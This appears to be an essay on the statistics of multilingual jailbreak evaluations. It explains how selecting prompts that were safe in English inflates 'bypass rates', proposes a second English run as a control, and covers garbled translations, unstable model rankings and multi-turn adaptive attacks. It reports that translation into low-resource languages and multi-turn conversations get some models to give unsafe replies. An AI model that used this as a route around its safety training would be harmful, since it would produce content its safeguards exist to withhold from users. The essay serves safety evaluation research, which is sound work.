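To find out whether translation gets a model to give answers it withholds in English, a tester can look only at the prompts the model answered safely in English. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) did this for ten models, using English and 78 low-resource languages. Its "bypass rate" is the share of those prompts that drew an unsafe reply in translation. The models' average rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

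Selecting prompts in this way can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model fails at random 20% of the time in every language, and a tester sends it 1,000 prompts once in English and once in Thai:

| | Safe in Thai | Unsafe in Thai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Unsafe in English | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 prompts that got a safe reply in English, 160 got an unsafe reply in Thai, so the bypass rate is 20%. The English failure rate for these 800 is zero only because the tester removed the prompts that failed in English. The bypass rate doesn't count another 160 prompts that got an unsafe reply in English and a safe one in Thai. The overall attack success rate (ASR) is 20% in both languages.

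Real replies vary enough for this to matter. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Larsen in which 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts when only the random seed or the level of randomness changed. In their own data, borderline prompts, which a model answers safely only some of the time, were more common in low-resource languages than in English.

The distortion can be large. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o graded Igbo replies and then regraded them in translation, changing 36% of its "safe" labels to "harmful". Changes from harmful to safe offset nearly half of these, so the share of all replies labelled harmful rose by only about 10 percentage points.

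Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) suggests that changes in both directions also matter in Migone's study. Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluations, describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with the same numbers of models and languages. For some models, the overall unsafe rate rose by less than six points outside English, yet the lowest bypass rate in Migone's study was 21.9%. If the two versions used similar replies, many of those models' bypasses were probably offset by prompts that drew unsafe replies in English and safe ones in translation.

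### A second English run as a control

To measure the effect of selection, the tester can send the 800 chosen prompts in English again, with the same settings. In the example, about 160 will fail this time. The effect of translation is the difference between the two rates:

effect = (failure rate in Thai) − (failure rate in the second English run)

The effect here is 20% − 20% = 0. If 35% had failed in Thai, the effect would be 15 percentage points. If the model always gave the same English reply, the second run would have no failures and the effect would be the full 35 percentage points.

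The second English run is necessary because the model's overall English ASR can overstate the control rate. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 prompts never fail and the other 500 fail 40% of the time, which again gives an ASR of 20%. The first English run removes about 200 of the risky prompts, so about 300 remain among the 800 prompts that passed. About 120 of these will fail in the second run, so the correct control rate is 15%. A tester who subtracted 20% would understate any real effect by five percentage points.

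If the tester has turned randomness off, running the same prompt again is uninformative because the model will usually give the same response. Rewording the prompt in English is then a better control, since translation changes the wording as well as the language. Translating the prompt into Thai and back into English would be better still, because the control would also contain some of the translator's errors.

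Testers who repeat each prompt must decide in advance how to combine the replies. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the unsafe rates for two mixed-language versions of 53 prompts differed by 5.7 points in the first set of replies and 11.3 points in the second. The difference was 13.2 points when a prompt counted as unsafe if either of its replies was unsafe.

### Garbled translations and unstable rankings

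Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, and that largely the same families were riskiest for most models. Welo Data had reported that the odds of an unsafe reply were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If the unsafe reply rate in those Indo-European languages were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be 41% to 45%.

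But machine translation is also worst in some of these languages, and can produce repetitive or meaningless text. Every model received the same translations, so bad translations could make the same languages look dangerous for every model. Welo Data wrote that human review and spot checks ensured the translations kept their meaning, but Migone treats garbled translation as a possible explanation for the shared ordering of languages.

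Differences between models are harder to explain this way because all the models received the same text. Migone found that the pattern across languages varied significantly from model to model, and that this variation persisted under every control. Some models may still handle garbled text better than others, which is a different ability from recognising harm.

Garbled replies also affect which prompts are counted. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, one large model repeated itself endlessly on most Amharic prompts, so its Amharic ASR of 9.0% covers only the prompts it answered, which may have been the easier ones. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* kept only the requests that passed its checks in all nine combinations of languages. This allowed exact comparisons but removed every copyright request and most of those about chemical and biological harm.

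The choice of prompts can also change which model looks safest. Migone calculated the bypass rate for the same replies with three ways of selecting prompts that were safe in English, and nine of the ten models changed rank. In an invented example, a test has 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones. Model A answers all 100 safely in English, while model B answers only 60 easy and 10 hard ones safely. In Thai, A fails on 10% of the easy prompts and 60% of the hard ones, and B fails on 20% and 70%. If each model is scored only on the prompts it answered safely in English, B looks safer, with a bypass rate of 27% against A's 30%, even though A fails less often on both kinds of prompt.

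| Prompts counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Those the model itself answered safely in English | 30 of 100 (30%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |
| Those both models answered safely in English | 12 of 70 (17%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |

Model B has the lower rate in the first row even though it is worse on both kinds of prompt, because its English failures removed most of the hard prompts from its own test. Using the same 70 prompts for both models corrects the comparison but leaves out 30 of the hardest prompts, so neither rate applies to the full test.

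Small changes in the rates can reorder Migone's models, because ten rates spread evenly between 21.9% and 44.4% would be only 2.5 points apart. A buyer could reasonably use such results to tell the top of the range from the bottom, but not to choose between models with adjacent rates.

### What adaptive conversations would require

Results from single messages may not predict results from conversations well. Marx and Dunaiski found that translated attacks were ineffective as single messages but effective over several turns. The formula cannot simply be applied to each turn, because prompt difficulty has a clear meaning only if every model receives the same prompt, and an adaptive user writes a different second message for each model and language.

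A formula for conversations would need terms for the turn, for earlier events such as a refusal, and for the simulated user's skill in the language. The user's skill would be the hardest to estimate. If one model plays every user, its clumsy Thai and the target's weak Thai safeguards both affect every Thai conversation, so testers cannot separate the two effects. They would need several simulated users or human testers, each working in several languages. The formula would also have to account for how replies in the same conversation influence one another.

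Comparing languages at later turns is also harder because conversations that have already failed drop out. Suppose a target always refuses 50 of 100 requests. On each of the other 50, it fails 40% of the time per turn in English and 90% in Thai. At turn 1, the failure rates are 20% and 45%. At turn 2, 80 English conversations remain and 12 fail (15%), while 55 Thai ones remain and about 4.5 fail (8%). The target now looks safer in Thai only because most of the requests it could fail on have already dropped out. STING's hazard ratios reduce this problem by comparing languages within the same task.

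With simulated users, a second English run means a complete new English conversation with the same persona and plan. Testers could also stop a conversation after two turns, translate it into Thai, and send the same third message many times in each language. This would isolate the effect of language at that turn, but the Thai history would contain replies that the target might never have written in Thai.

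Both designs need many repetitions. Running ten five-turn conversations for every combination of prompt, configuration and language in Zhang and colleagues' study would take about 9.6 million replies and as many user messages. Testing fewer models with more repetitions would require fewer messages and show how much two conversations in the same language differ by chance.
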